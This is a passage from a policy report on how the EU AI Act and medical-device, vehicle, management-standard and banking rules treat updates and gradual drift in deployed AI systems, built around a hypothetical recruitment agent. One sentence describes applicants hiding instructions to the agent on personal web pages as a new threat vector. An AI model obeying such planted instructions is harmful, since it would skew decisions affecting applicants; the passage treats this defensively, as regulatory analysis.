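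Under the Blue Guide, the provider also need not repeat tests or produce new documents for aspects that the modification does not affect. If the provider of the recruitment agent changed only the interview calendar, it could presumably keep its old results on ranking accuracy. Showing that an aspect is unaffected is easier with ordinary software, where engineers can often establish that one component does not affect another. In an agent, a sentence added to the standing instructions for scheduling goes into the same prompt as the ranking criteria, and only a test can show whether the rankings stay the same.

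Under a closely related definition in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products, a substantial modification is a change after supply that affects compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements or alters the intended purpose that the manufacturer assessed. The definition does not mention foresight, but the Commission's draft guidance makes it relevant. According to CERRE, the test in the guidance is whether a software update introduces new or greater risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. Relevant factors include whether the update opens new threat vectors, enables new attack scenarios, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The guidance also gives examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications.

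If the provider lets the recruitment agent browse applicants' personal websites, an applicant could hide instructions to the agent on a web page. That is a new threat vector, so the change is quite possibly a substantial modification under the Cyber Resilience Act. The recruiters' corrections about career breaks would probably not count as one, because they come from authorised users and give attackers no new opening. CERRE therefore recommends the guidance for its method of separating routine from substantial updates, but does not suggest copying its thresholds into the AI Act.

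### Five changes to one recruitment system

CERRE applies the AI Act's test to a hypothetical retailer that buys a system to screen job applications. The provider has assessed the system for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs against a set competency profile. Later, the retailer's HR department also uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate it, because the purpose has shifted to a separate use in Annex III and both the new data and the new feature may alter the risks. The retailer would then become the provider. CERRE also describes four smaller changes but leaves their status largely open.

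In the first case, the retailer keeps the system as it is but uses it for all its vacancies, including senior ones. CERRE treats this as ambiguous because the purpose expands within a single use listed in Annex III. The definition also requires a change *to an AI system*, and here only the use has changed. The retailer may well be breaching its duties as a deployer by ignoring the instructions for use, but it is doubtful whether it has modified anything. The rule that makes someone a provider for changing a system's purpose does not apply, because it covers only systems that were not high-risk before. Yet the system is as untested for applicants to the finance department as it would be if someone had rewritten it.

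In the second, HR retrains the model at intervals on the last twelve months of applications, and performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. If the provider planned the retraining and set limits on such shifts, the change is outside the definition. If not, the answer depends on whether the shift affects compliance, for example because the accuracy figures in the instructions no longer hold for older applicants. Even routine retraining can affect compliance, because training on past decisions can carry a bias forward every year without any single round looking unusual.

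The third involves no new code or data. HR uses the vendor's settings screen to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The vendor clearly expected customers to change these settings, but it may not have assessed every combination, and a customer that gives most of the weight to uninterrupted employment will get a very different shortlist. A careful vendor would test a range of settings, record that range in the conformity assessment and block everything outside it. Stored corrections are similar, but they are written in ordinary language and have no minimum or maximum, so it is much harder for the provider to define a safe range.

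Finally, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, and the system's predictive accuracy changes considerably. Of the four changes, this is the strongest candidate for creating a legally new system. Replacing the model is at least as fundamental a change as replacing the operating system, which is the recital's example, and a general warning that "the model may be upgraded" is not a prediction of how the upgrade will affect rankings. If the assessment named the tests that any replacement must pass, the vendor has a much better argument that the system is not new. The vendor may want to try the new model on some applicants first. According to CERRE, such a trial within a live service could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system, which could require a new assessment.

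All four depend heavily on how broadly the vendor scoped its first assessment. CERRE describes this as a strategic choice, because it determines who has to reassess the system later. Assessing the system for all job roles and a wide range of settings requires more testing before the first sale, while a narrow assessment saves the vendor money but makes its customers more likely to make a change that legally creates a new system.

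### Whether it is still the same system

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the AI Act contains an implicit answer to an old philosophical question, whether a thing remains the same thing as it changes. The conformity assessment fixes what the system is, post-market monitoring follows it over time, and a substantial modification marks the point where it legally becomes a different system.

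Ferrario makes the answer explicit by adapting a theory of artefacts by the philosophers Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas, which focuses less on an object's parts than on its function and the standards it has to meet. Ferrario describes an AI system by its technical function, its *trustworthiness profile* (its commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, with a way to measure each) and its *trustworthiness level* (a grade that summarises the measurements). A system is the same at two different times if all three are the same at both. The Act specifies when a system stops being the same but doesn't fully explain what makes it stay the same.

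One of Ferrario's examples is a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of a respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. Hospital engineers make further changes through an interface that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree. Unless the provider had settled the changes in advance, the clinicians are right on Ferrario's criteria, because the new constraints and explanations alter the system's profile. Stable accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a system has stayed the same.

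The grade is more questionable. Ferrario wants it to combine accuracy, safety, fairness and other measures, so that a small, temporary dip in one does not force a reassessment if the others remain high. But Articles 8 to 15 set separate requirements, and nothing in the definition of substantial modification allows better accuracy to make up for worse discrimination. A combined grade could hide the kind of change that affected applicants with career breaks. It would be safer to give each requirement its own minimum and use the grade only for variation above those minimums.

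Ferrario also points out that, for high-risk systems that are not part of another regulated product, the Act has no test of whether two copies are the same system at the same moment. This affects the provider in the earlier example, which has 200 employers and 200 running configurations. If an authority finds discrimination in one configuration, somebody has to decide whether the other 199 need correcting too. If one employer's agent has drifted far enough to be a new system, the provider needs to know whether its test results still apply to the rest. Ferrario's criteria would require comparing each copy's function, profile and current level, which is possible only if the provider measures each copy separately.

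### Changes that users cannot see

Many changes are too small to legally create a new system but large enough to mislead users. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines cases where an expert cannot explain why a system now gives a different answer to the same input. The term comes from Hatherley's earlier work, and the paper treats update opacity mainly as a problem of access to information. There may be no usable record of the change, the record may be in a technical file that the user has no time to open, or the user may read it and still not understand what to do differently.

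Their main example is a system that helps doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait and re-evaluate. After eight months of use, an update to the hospitals' scanners alters the images, so the provider retrains the model on newer cases. Average performance improves slightly, and the system stays within its approved limits. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and borderline cases change category more often. Doctors who had learned when to trust the system are relying on experience with the old version.

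Suppose a doctor who does not know about the update then decides to wait, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it introduced the system. Neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. Similarly, suppose a recruiter has learned from experience that the agent undervalues foreign degrees and corrects for this by hand. If an update fixes the problem and the recruiter does not know about it, the recruiter will overcorrect.

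Announcing every update would bury users in messages, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold. The provider records a set of measurements *m* when it first deploys the system, at time *t*<sub>0</sub>, and again after each update, at time *t*<sub>i</sub>. It informs users if

Δ(*m*(*t*<sub>0</sub>), *m*(*t*<sub>i</sub>)) > ε

where Δ is a measure of the distance between the two sets and ε is a limit chosen for the setting. The simplest distance is the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose the recruitment agent starts with an accuracy of 0.90, and applicants with career breaks are shortlisted at 0.96 times the rate of others. Later, the figures are 0.91 and 0.78. The distance is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, and with a limit of 0.10 the provider has to tell the recruiters. If it had measured only accuracy, the distance would have been 0.01 and nobody would have heard anything.

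Each update is compared with the first deployment, so a long series of small updates cannot go unnoticed merely because each one resembles the last. This is an advantage over an ordinary change log. However, the rule applies when the provider releases an update, and an agent storing a correction in its memory is not a release. The provider of such an agent would have to choose its own measurement dates. The proposal is also still conceptual, and Ferrario and Hatherley leave it to future work to test whether such notices help people use changing systems well.

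### Change without an event

For Nannini and colleagues, the legal problem of drift is where to draw the line between adaptive behaviour that the provider anticipated and substantial modification. It helps to sort changes in a running agent into anticipated adaptation, continued learning and emergent drift.

| Class of change | In the recruitment agent | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated adaptation | It consults its tools in a different order for each vacancy, as the provider described and tested | No substantial modification, because the provider foresaw it |
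| Continued learning | It stores recruiters' corrections, and later rankings reflect them | Exempt as far as the provider set out and assessed the changes in advance |
| Emergent drift | The corrections together push down applicants with career breaks, which nobody planned | A substantial modification if it affects compliance, but one with no obvious date or author |

Continued learning can turn into emergent drift without any technical sign. The correction that takes the agent past the provider's limits is stored like the earlier ones, and it may be a reasonable comment about one candidate. An engineer who inspected each memory entry might find nothing wrong.

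Suppose the provider's assessment allows a gap of five percentage points between the shortlisting rates of equally qualified applicants with and without career breaks. The gap starts at zero, and each of 100 corrections widens it by a tenth of a point. No single correction makes a noticeable difference, but the 51st takes the gap over the limit. The definition refers to "a change", and it is unclear whether that means the 51st correction, all 100 together or the resulting behaviour. The provider will never find a substantial modification if it compares the agent with its state on the previous day, but it will find one if it compares the agent with the assessed baseline, though it may not be able to tell when the modification happened.

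A legal test can handle gradual change by setting a measurable limit. Car tyres wear down a little every day, for example, and the law sets a minimum tread depth. The AI Act could work the same way for agents if providers set numerical limits and checked agents against them often enough. But the Act leaves both the limits and the timing of checks to the provider, and Ferrario considers it practically untenable to anticipate and assess every permissible change, especially for systems built on generative AI. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

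Even when the provider detects the drift, it may struggle to decide what to reassess. If the agent keeps running, its memory will change again before the assessment is finished. The provider could freeze a copy and assess that, but the result would apply to the running agent only if the employer also stopped it from learning. Deleting the harmful corrections might restore the originally assessed behaviour, and by Ferrario's criteria that would bring back the old system. Article 43 has no rule for a system that becomes a new one and later reverts to the old one.

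The test also applies to only one system at a time. CERRE describes a hospital where one system grades patients' risk before surgery and another uses that grade to set the alarm thresholds on the ward. The provider of the first system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, so the change is probably not a substantial modification. The ward system may now miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has changed it. The same problem would arise with a recruitment agent that takes its input from another company's CV-parsing agent.

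General-purpose agents may have no assessed baseline against which to measure change. Suppose a company gives all its staff an office assistant that can plan tasks and use internal systems, and a manager asks it to "sort out the vacancy in accounts". The assistant might rank the applicants, although neither its provider nor the employer set it up to do so. CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to such cases because the high-risk purpose emerges from the system's own behaviour rather than from anyone's deliberate choice.

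For gradual change, CERRE suggests periodically checking whether many small updates have together amounted to a substantial modification. This would at least require a comparison with the original baseline, which the definition leaves open. CERRE acknowledges that the check would add to the compliance burden. It otherwise wants routine updates to stay outside the test, so that providers do not avoid improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the paper's series, and such companies have an obvious interest in updating freely. The concern about discouraging improvements is still reasonable, because a recruitment provider that had to reassess its agent after every correction would probably switch off the memory or stop fixing mistakes.

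### The guidelines that are still missing

The European Commission is legally required to issue guidelines on how the substantial modification test works in practice, according to its *Article 96* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026. In a notice reproduced in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission promised to issue them during 2026. CERRE still described them as forthcoming in June, and they do not appear to have been published by early December.

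CERRE recommends that the guidelines include criteria for when a change affects compliance, lists of changes that do and do not qualify, and a typology that separates changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the organisation. Revised instructions and new tools would be changes to the surrounding system. Memory that builds up in use has no clear place in the typology. Until the guidelines appear, providers can consult national material such as AESIA's *Conformity assessment guideline*, which has a section on assessment after a substantial modification.

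## Approving changes in advance: medical devices and vehicles

Regulators of medical devices and cars have dealt with changing software for years, and both let a manufacturer (the provider, in the AI Act's terms) update an approved product without repeating the whole approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some future changes together with the device. Under the United Nations' vehicle rules, regulators instead certify the manufacturer's process for making updates, and an identification number is tied to the approved software.

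### How the FDA approves a change before it happens

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A manufacturer that later makes a significant change generally has to file a new submission. This works better for a scanner than for the AI model that reads its images, because the model may need retraining when hospitals buy new equipment or start to see different patients. By June 2026, the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices. It authorised most of them through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

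The FDA proposed the *predetermined change control plan* in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022. The plan lists permitted future changes and how the manufacturer will test each one. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device and cites the plan's version number in the authorisation letter. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without asking again, as long as it follows the plan. Article 43(4) of the AI Act also exempts changes that a provider set out beforehand. However, the recruitment agent's provider would assess its own list, while a device manufacturer needs the FDA's agreement.

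The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains the three parts of a plan in detail. The current edition, from August 2025, has the same three parts. Neither edition is binding, but a manufacturer that takes a different route must still satisfy the law.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. In the first part of the plan, the *description of modifications*, the manufacturer specifies the change and the performance the retrained program must achieve. Its false-alarm rate must be significantly lower, and its *sensitivity*, the share of real emergencies it detects, must stay within a set margin of the original's. The FDA does not specify the numbers. If the original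 detected 92% of emergencies and the margin was two percentage points, for example, the manufacturer would have to show, allowing for sampling error, that the retrained version detects at least 90%.

The FDA recommends listing only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. It also recommends stating how often updates will happen, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

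The second part, the *modification protocol*, covers data, retraining, testing and release. For the alarm program, the manufacturer would explain:

- how it will collect new patient records and keep the test cases separate from the training data;
- which parts of the model it may retrain, and what triggers the retraining;
- which measurements, statistical tests and pass marks it will use;
- how it will install the update, inform users and monitor the results.

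If the new version misses a pass mark because of the planned change, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release the change.

The FDA wants the tests to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, so that a series of small declines is detected. If each update to the alarm program lowered its sensitivity by one percentage point, the third update, at 89% sensitivity, would fail the comparison with the original even though it would be within the allowed margin of the second.

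In the third part, the *impact assessment*, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias. It also has to consider how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect would be. Cumulative change was a major concern at a workshop that the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held in February 2026. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that participants strongly agreed that many minor updates can add up to a different risk profile, but could not say at what point the product becomes a new one. The MHRA supports change control plans, but UK law does not yet formally provide for them.

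### What falls outside a plan

Changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also thinks it would have difficulty assessing most changes to the *indications for use*, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for, before they happen. Its examples show where the limits lie:

| Device | Change the plan allows | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within the margin | Claiming that the program predicts instability before it begins |
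| Skin-lesion analysis for doctors | Use on smartphones whose cameras meet the minimum specifications | Use with thermal cameras, or a version for patients |
| Ventilator settings | Retraining for a specified group of patients at particular sites | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
| Feeding-tube X-rays | Better detection of misplaced tubes, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung as well |

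The ventilator example shows how strict the arrangement is. The manufacturer had listed the retraining, and the new version might have been good, but the manufacturer could not run the test it had promised. The FDA agreed to a change together with a method, so a manufacturer that wants to use a different method generally has to go back to the agency. If it introduces a significant change that departs from the plan, selling the device can become illegal, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

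In the alarm example, the ability to predict instability emerged during retraining that the plan allowed. The manufacturer had not expected it and had no agreed way to test it. The manufacturer needs a new submission because it wants to advertise the ability. It would not advertise a harmful side effect of the same retraining, so it would have to find the effect through the tests and monitoring it had already chosen.

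The FDA expects that manufacturers will generally need a new submission to amend a plan, for example to add a change they forgot, because the plan is part of what the FDA authorised. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the August 2025 edition of the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission, with a flowchart and worked scenarios.

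The FDA's guidance expressly covers *continuous learning*, in which software updates the model, possibly continuously, without a person approving each step. The agency says only that it will "consider" plans for such updates, and it advises manufacturers to set boundaries for them and discuss them with the agency early. It also allows local changes, so a device could learn differently in each hospital if the plan describes which local conditions justify this. The testing requirements are probably a bigger obstacle than getting permission. A program that retrained itself every night would need a steady supply of new cases with known correct answers, kept separate from the cases it had learned from.

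### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a study by Patryk Dabek of Washington University and colleagues, who found that of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, 43 (5.4%) had a plan. Manufacturers can still change the other 751 devices, but they have to file a new submission for each significant change.

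Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices. They found that manufacturers with differing levels of experience had obtained plans, so inexperience does not seem to be the main obstacle, but they did not establish what is. One plausible reason is that a manufacturer must pay for a plan's detailed preparation before it knows which updates it will need. The period also includes most of 2023 and 2024, before the FDA issued its final guidance.

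The available information on the plans was often incomplete. It included a list of changes for 90% of them, a protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. These gaps may partly reflect what manufacturers disclosed, so they do not prove that the FDA approved plans without the missing parts.

Among devices with a notification plan, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, while only 33% used a notice in the device's interface. New labelling probably does little to reduce the update opacity that Ferrario and Hatherley describe, because doctors who already know a program are unlikely to reread its instructions.

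### Whether monitoring finds problems

The arrangement relies on monitoring as well as testing before each update, because a device can get worse without being updated. There is little evidence that monitoring would detect this. The technology company IntuitionLabs says about 5% of AI devices have any adverse-event report. It also cites a review of 691 devices in which 5.8% were eventually recalled, mostly for software defects.

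These low figures could mean that the devices are safe, or that hospitals do not notice the devices' failures. An adverse-event report depends on somebody connecting the harm to the device. If a program fails to flag a tumour and the radiologist also misses it, the delay in diagnosis may look like ordinary human error. The FDA implicitly recognises this problem in its guidance by asking manufacturers how they will track misdiagnoses that do not qualify as adverse events. Evidence from before approval does not settle whether the devices are safe either, because the same review found that randomised trial data were cited for only 1.6% of them and patients' health outcomes were reported for fewer than 1%.

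The recalls show that the system can find and correct some faults, but they provide little evidence about whether monitoring can detect drift. A software defect is usually a fault in a particular release, and engineers can reproduce it on another copy. A slow fall in accuracy at one hospital is harder to find, especially if nobody there regularly compares the program's answers with the final diagnoses.

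US authorities have begun to look for better methods. In September 2025, the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. Congress then required the agency to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee these devices after deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices over their life cycle has been a draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

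The most concrete step came in December 2026, when ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor AI devices in use. Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the project will collect more than 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish results on dashboards. It will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so useful results will take time, and it does not itself enforce anything.

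Hospitals also have to decide what to do when monitoring finds a problem. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advised buyers to work out how they would notice a failing device and who would have the authority to stop using it. Detecting a decline in performance does not protect patients if each department thinks another is responsible for switching the program off.

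### Software updates in vehicles

Carmakers regularly update the software in vehicles they have already sold, often over the internet. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, governs these updates in countries that apply it. Under the UN system, an authority approves a *vehicle type*, and the manufacturer then builds many vehicles to match. An update could make vehicles on the road differ from the approved type.

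To get a vehicle type approved under the regulation, a manufacturer first needs a certificate for its *software update management system*, the procedures it uses to plan, check, document and deliver updates. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can check during that time whether the manufacturer still meets the requirements.

For each update, the procedures must establish which vehicles should receive it, whether it is compatible with their hardware and software, and which other systems depend on the part being changed. The manufacturer must also assess whether the update affects any characteristic that the authority approved, or adds a function that the vehicle did not have at approval. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must get an extension or a new approval before sending it out.

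This gives the manufacturer less advance permission than an FDA plan does. The FDA agrees to specific future changes, while the vehicle authority checks that the manufacturer can recognise when it needs to ask for approval. The vehicle system handles unforeseen updates better, but it relies on the manufacturer to classify each one correctly.

The regulation also provides for an identification number called the RXSWIN, where X is the number of another UN regulation. For example, Regulation 79 covers steering, so the number for approved steering software is the R79SWIN. One number can cover software in several of the car's control units. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions covered by each number, along with data such as cryptographic hashes for checking that the files are intact.

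If an update requires an extension or a new approval, the manufacturer must give the software a new RXSWIN. A change in how strongly the car corrects its course might require a new RXSWIN for the steering software, while new colours on the navigation screen would not. An inspector can normally read the number through the car's diagnostic port and look up the approval it belongs to. If the car does not store the number, the manufacturer must tell the authority which software versions belong to which approvals.

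The number is useful because the register links it to particular files and the approval links it to particular requirements. On its own it is only a label, like an ordinary software version number. The vehicle must also protect the number and the software against unauthorised changes. If a wireless update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or go into a safe state. The manufacturer must inform the user about an update before installing it.

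### Monitoring automated cars on the road

A car whose software never changes can still meet a situation that its designers did not expect, so the UN rules for automated driving add duties that continue after approval. The first of these rules, Regulation 157, has applied since January 2021 and covers systems that take over driving in a motorway lane. Manufacturers must monitor safety-relevant incidents that the system causes, look for gaps in the system's safety and update the vehicles where necessary. They must report critical incidents, such as collisions with other road users, to the approval authority. The vehicle must also record when the system was active and when it prompted the driver to take over, which helps investigators establish whether the driver or the system was driving.

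UN Regulation 157 already applies to lane-keeping systems, and the UN has been preparing a wider regulation for automated driving systems. The wider regulation combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a documented argument that the system is safe, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring and reporting in service. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations was scheduled to vote on it in June 2026.

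Cars are easier to monitor in service than many AI systems because a collision is visible and the vehicle records data about it. The recruitment agent's mistakes are harder to count, since an applicant who never gets an interview usually does not learn why.

### A permitted update that affects other systems

Even a well-tested update can cause trouble outside the product it belongs to. CERRE's hospital, mentioned earlier for its ward alarms, has four AI systems from different vendors, and each performs acceptably on its own:

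| System | What it does | What it takes from another system |
|---|---|---|
| A: risk before surgery | Estimates the risk of death or major complications | Nothing from the other three |
| B: anaesthesia | Suggests how much anaesthetic to give | The risk rating from A |
| C: ward monitoring | Warns staff when a patient is getting worse | The risk class from A, which sets the alarm threshold |
| D: bed management | Helps allocate beds and plan discharges | The probability of deterioration from C |

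The permitted recalibration of System A uses a larger and more recent group of patients and makes its scores more accurate for elderly people. But the providers of Systems B and C validated their systems with the old scores, and the same score now refers to a different mix of patients.

For example, System A might now assign a lower risk class to an elderly patient it used to classify as high-risk. The new classification may be correct on average. But System C gives lower-risk patients looser alarm thresholds to reduce unnecessary alarms, and its provider chose those thresholds for the patients who used to be in that class. The alarm may now come later than it should. System D could then receive too low a probability of deterioration and support moving the patient out of intensive care too soon.

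System A's provider could follow an FDA-style plan and still miss this problem. Its tests would compare the new risk scores with what happened to patients, and the scores would look better. The plan's impact assessment covers effects on the device's own software and hardware, but not necessarily on another vendor's product. Regulation 156 comes closer to addressing the problem because it requires carmakers to identify which systems in the vehicle depend on the changed software. But a carmaker is responsible for the whole vehicle, whereas in CERRE's example the hospital connected products from four companies.

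The hospital is probably in the best position to notice, since it can see all four systems. It could keep a list of which systems use each other's results, ask vendors to warn it before an update, and run the old and new versions of System A side by side for a while. It would need the vendors' cooperation and a staff member who knows that a better risk score can make an alarm worse.

### Changes that nobody lists or makes

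An FDA plan works only for changes that a manufacturer can describe and test beforehand. Participants in the MHRA's workshop said a plan should also exclude changes that nobody can monitor adequately. They found language models particularly difficult, because the intended purpose is often broad, the behaviour can evolve, and the underlying model may change without the manufacturer clearly seeing it. One product they discussed summarises patients' records for doctors.

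By June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, so its record with change control plans comes from other kinds of AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's quality rules require new verification after release when the design changes, but that a generative system's performance may drift without any distinct change to trigger it.

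The paper's suggestions include repeating benchmark tests at intervals, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for declining performance. The results from before approval would serve as the baseline, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* by the consultancy Innolitics. Testing on fixed dates removes part of the difficulty because it does not depend on anybody reporting a change. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics welcomes this as cheaper for companies and more informative for the FDA. Lenz is more cautious, noting that the agency has been reluctant to make that trade in practice, even though earlier guidance allowed it. The weak evidence on monitoring so far is a good reason for caution.

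Changes by an outside supplier are a separate problem. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* points out that manufacturers may have to monitor the foundation model their product is built on as well as their own model. A plan can specify which tests a replacement model must pass, but the manufacturer can run them before the switch only if the supplier announces the replacement in advance or keeps the old model available.

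Both approval systems also need someone who decides to make a change and can stop it from being released. The manufacturer of the intensive-care alarm decides to retrain it, tests the new version and keeps the old one if the new one fails. A carmaker can stop an update before it reaches the first vehicle. But a recruiter who corrects the recruitment agent does not think of this as changing the software, and the provider cannot test the correction before the agent uses it.

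## Management standards and supervisory guidance

UN Regulation 156 requires a carmaker to hold a certificate for its update procedures as well as an approval for each type of vehicle. Several instruments for AI cover only procedures. Under these, an outsider may examine how an organisation builds, runs and changes its AI systems, but nobody approves the systems themselves. This approach could suit agents, because an organisation with good procedures might notice a harmful change that was not listed in any plan.

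### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for an AI *management system*, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and reviews an organisation uses to control its work with AI. Both developers and users of AI can follow it, so the recruitment agent's provider and the employer could each obtain a certificate.

The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, and assess its risks and the effects of its systems on individuals and society. An annex lists controls, and the organisation records which it applies and why it has left out the rest. One control requires documented arrangements for monitoring, repairs, updates and support. Another requires event logs, at least while the system is in use. The organisation chooses what to measure and log.

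Under the standard, the company must repeat its risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. It must also control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones. That last requirement fits the recruitment agent's drift, but the company can review a change only after noticing it, and the standard doesn't specify how to look for one.

Certificates are issued by independent certification bodies, not by ISO. The certification body audits the organisation, usually every three years, with shorter audits in between at least once a year. The auditor reads policies, interviews staff and checks a sample of records. For the recruitment agent, these might include the risk assessment, the monthly performance reports and the response to an applicant's complaint. An auditor can discover that the company skipped a review it had promised, but would not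 normally test the agent's rankings.

Suppose the provider passes its audit in March, and recruiters' corrections then shift the rankings between April and September. The provider's procedure requires a monthly report on overall accuracy, and staff write every report on time. The following March, the auditor finds the records complete, and the provider rightly keeps its certificate because it followed its procedures. But an applicant can't learn from the certificate whether the agent treats career breaks fairly.

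A certificate also has a defined scope, which might include the provider's development team but leave out the team that hosts the agent for customers. An employer relying on a certificate should ask whether its scope includes the recruitment agent and whether the auditor looked at any of the agent's records. Any such records describe the agent as it was before the audit. The certificate also does not establish compliance with the AI Act's quality management duty. The European standards bodies are writing prEN 18286 for that duty.

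### Engineering processes and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 5338 deals more with engineering than with management. It adapts the international standards on system and software life cycles and adds processes specific to AI. One of these is *continuous validation*, in which staff keep checking that a model performs acceptably after it goes into use. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to arrange monitoring, and ISO/IEC 5338 describes the work involved, so the two can be used together. An assessor who followed ISO/IEC 5338 would see test results and validation records for individual systems, which reveal more about a particular agent than a company-wide policy does. However, the standard does not set a pass mark for those results, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that a company follows ISO/IEC 5338.

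The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary, and NIST does not certify compliance with it. The framework's four functions are to set up responsibilities and policies (*govern*), work out a system's context and possible harms (*map*), test and track the risks (*measure*), and decide what to do about them (*manage*). Under the framework, an organisation should monitor a system in use and be able to deactivate it if its results do not fit the intended use. The monitoring plan should also cover incidents and changes.

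A company could follow all of this and still have no technical means of stopping a particular action. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* that NIST's framework and certification standards such as AIUC-1 specify what a control must achieve but deliberately don't specify how. For example, one AIUC-1 objective is to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". The recruitment agent's provider might pursue this with an instruction in the prompt or with a read-only database account, which offer very different protection.

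The NIST framework leaves the mechanism open for a good reason, since it has to work for a hospital, a bank and a small software company. But this means that knowing an organisation follows the framework reveals little about how it controls an agent. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, find that the framework lacks specifics on agents' identity, on how an organisation discovers which agents it has, and on authorisation and audit during operation. They are concerned about hospitals accumulating overlapping agents that have no clear owner and keep their access to tools after the original task has ended.

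Prakash and colleagues compared their own, more detailed framework with a simplified version of NIST's by simulating small, medium and large healthcare organisations over six months. Theirs did better on all seven measures, but this is weak evidence against NIST's framework. They assumed all the probabilities of incidents and detection, and their simplified NIST version did not explicitly include the automation and policy enforcement built into their own. In the simulation, about 80% of the benefit disappeared if an organisation stopped halfway through adopting the new framework. That figure depends on the same assumptions, but some loss is plausible because procedures only help while people keep following them.

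### How banks check their models

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, price investments and detect fraud. A bad model can lose a bank a lot of money before anyone notices, so bank supervisors want to know how each bank checks its models. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance that shaped these checks for fifteen years.

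A bank first needs an inventory of its models, so that it knows what to check, and then needs to validate them. Under the guidance published by the OCC (2011), the people who validate a model should generally not be those who built or use it, and should have no stake in the result. They also need the authority to challenge the developers. If they find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model until it has resolved them, except under very tight constraints.

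Validation has three parts:

- an evaluation of whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense;
- ongoing monitoring of whether the bank has implemented the model properly and whether it performs as intended;
- *outcomes analysis*, which compares the model's results with what actually happened.

Outcomes analysis of a credit model might compare predicted defaults with actual ones. If the model predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default and 5% did, the bank would investigate whether the difference was due to chance or a fault in the model. When developers adjust a model, they should test the old and new versions' predictions against the same actual outcomes. If the new version is no better, the bank should probably not switch to it yet.

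The 2011 guidance called for reviewing each model at least once a year and validating material changes. It also recommended repeating the full validation at a fixed interval. The yearly review is useful for systems that drift because it happens even if nobody reports a change. But a year is a long time for an agent that stores new corrections every day, and the review might only confirm the earlier validation.

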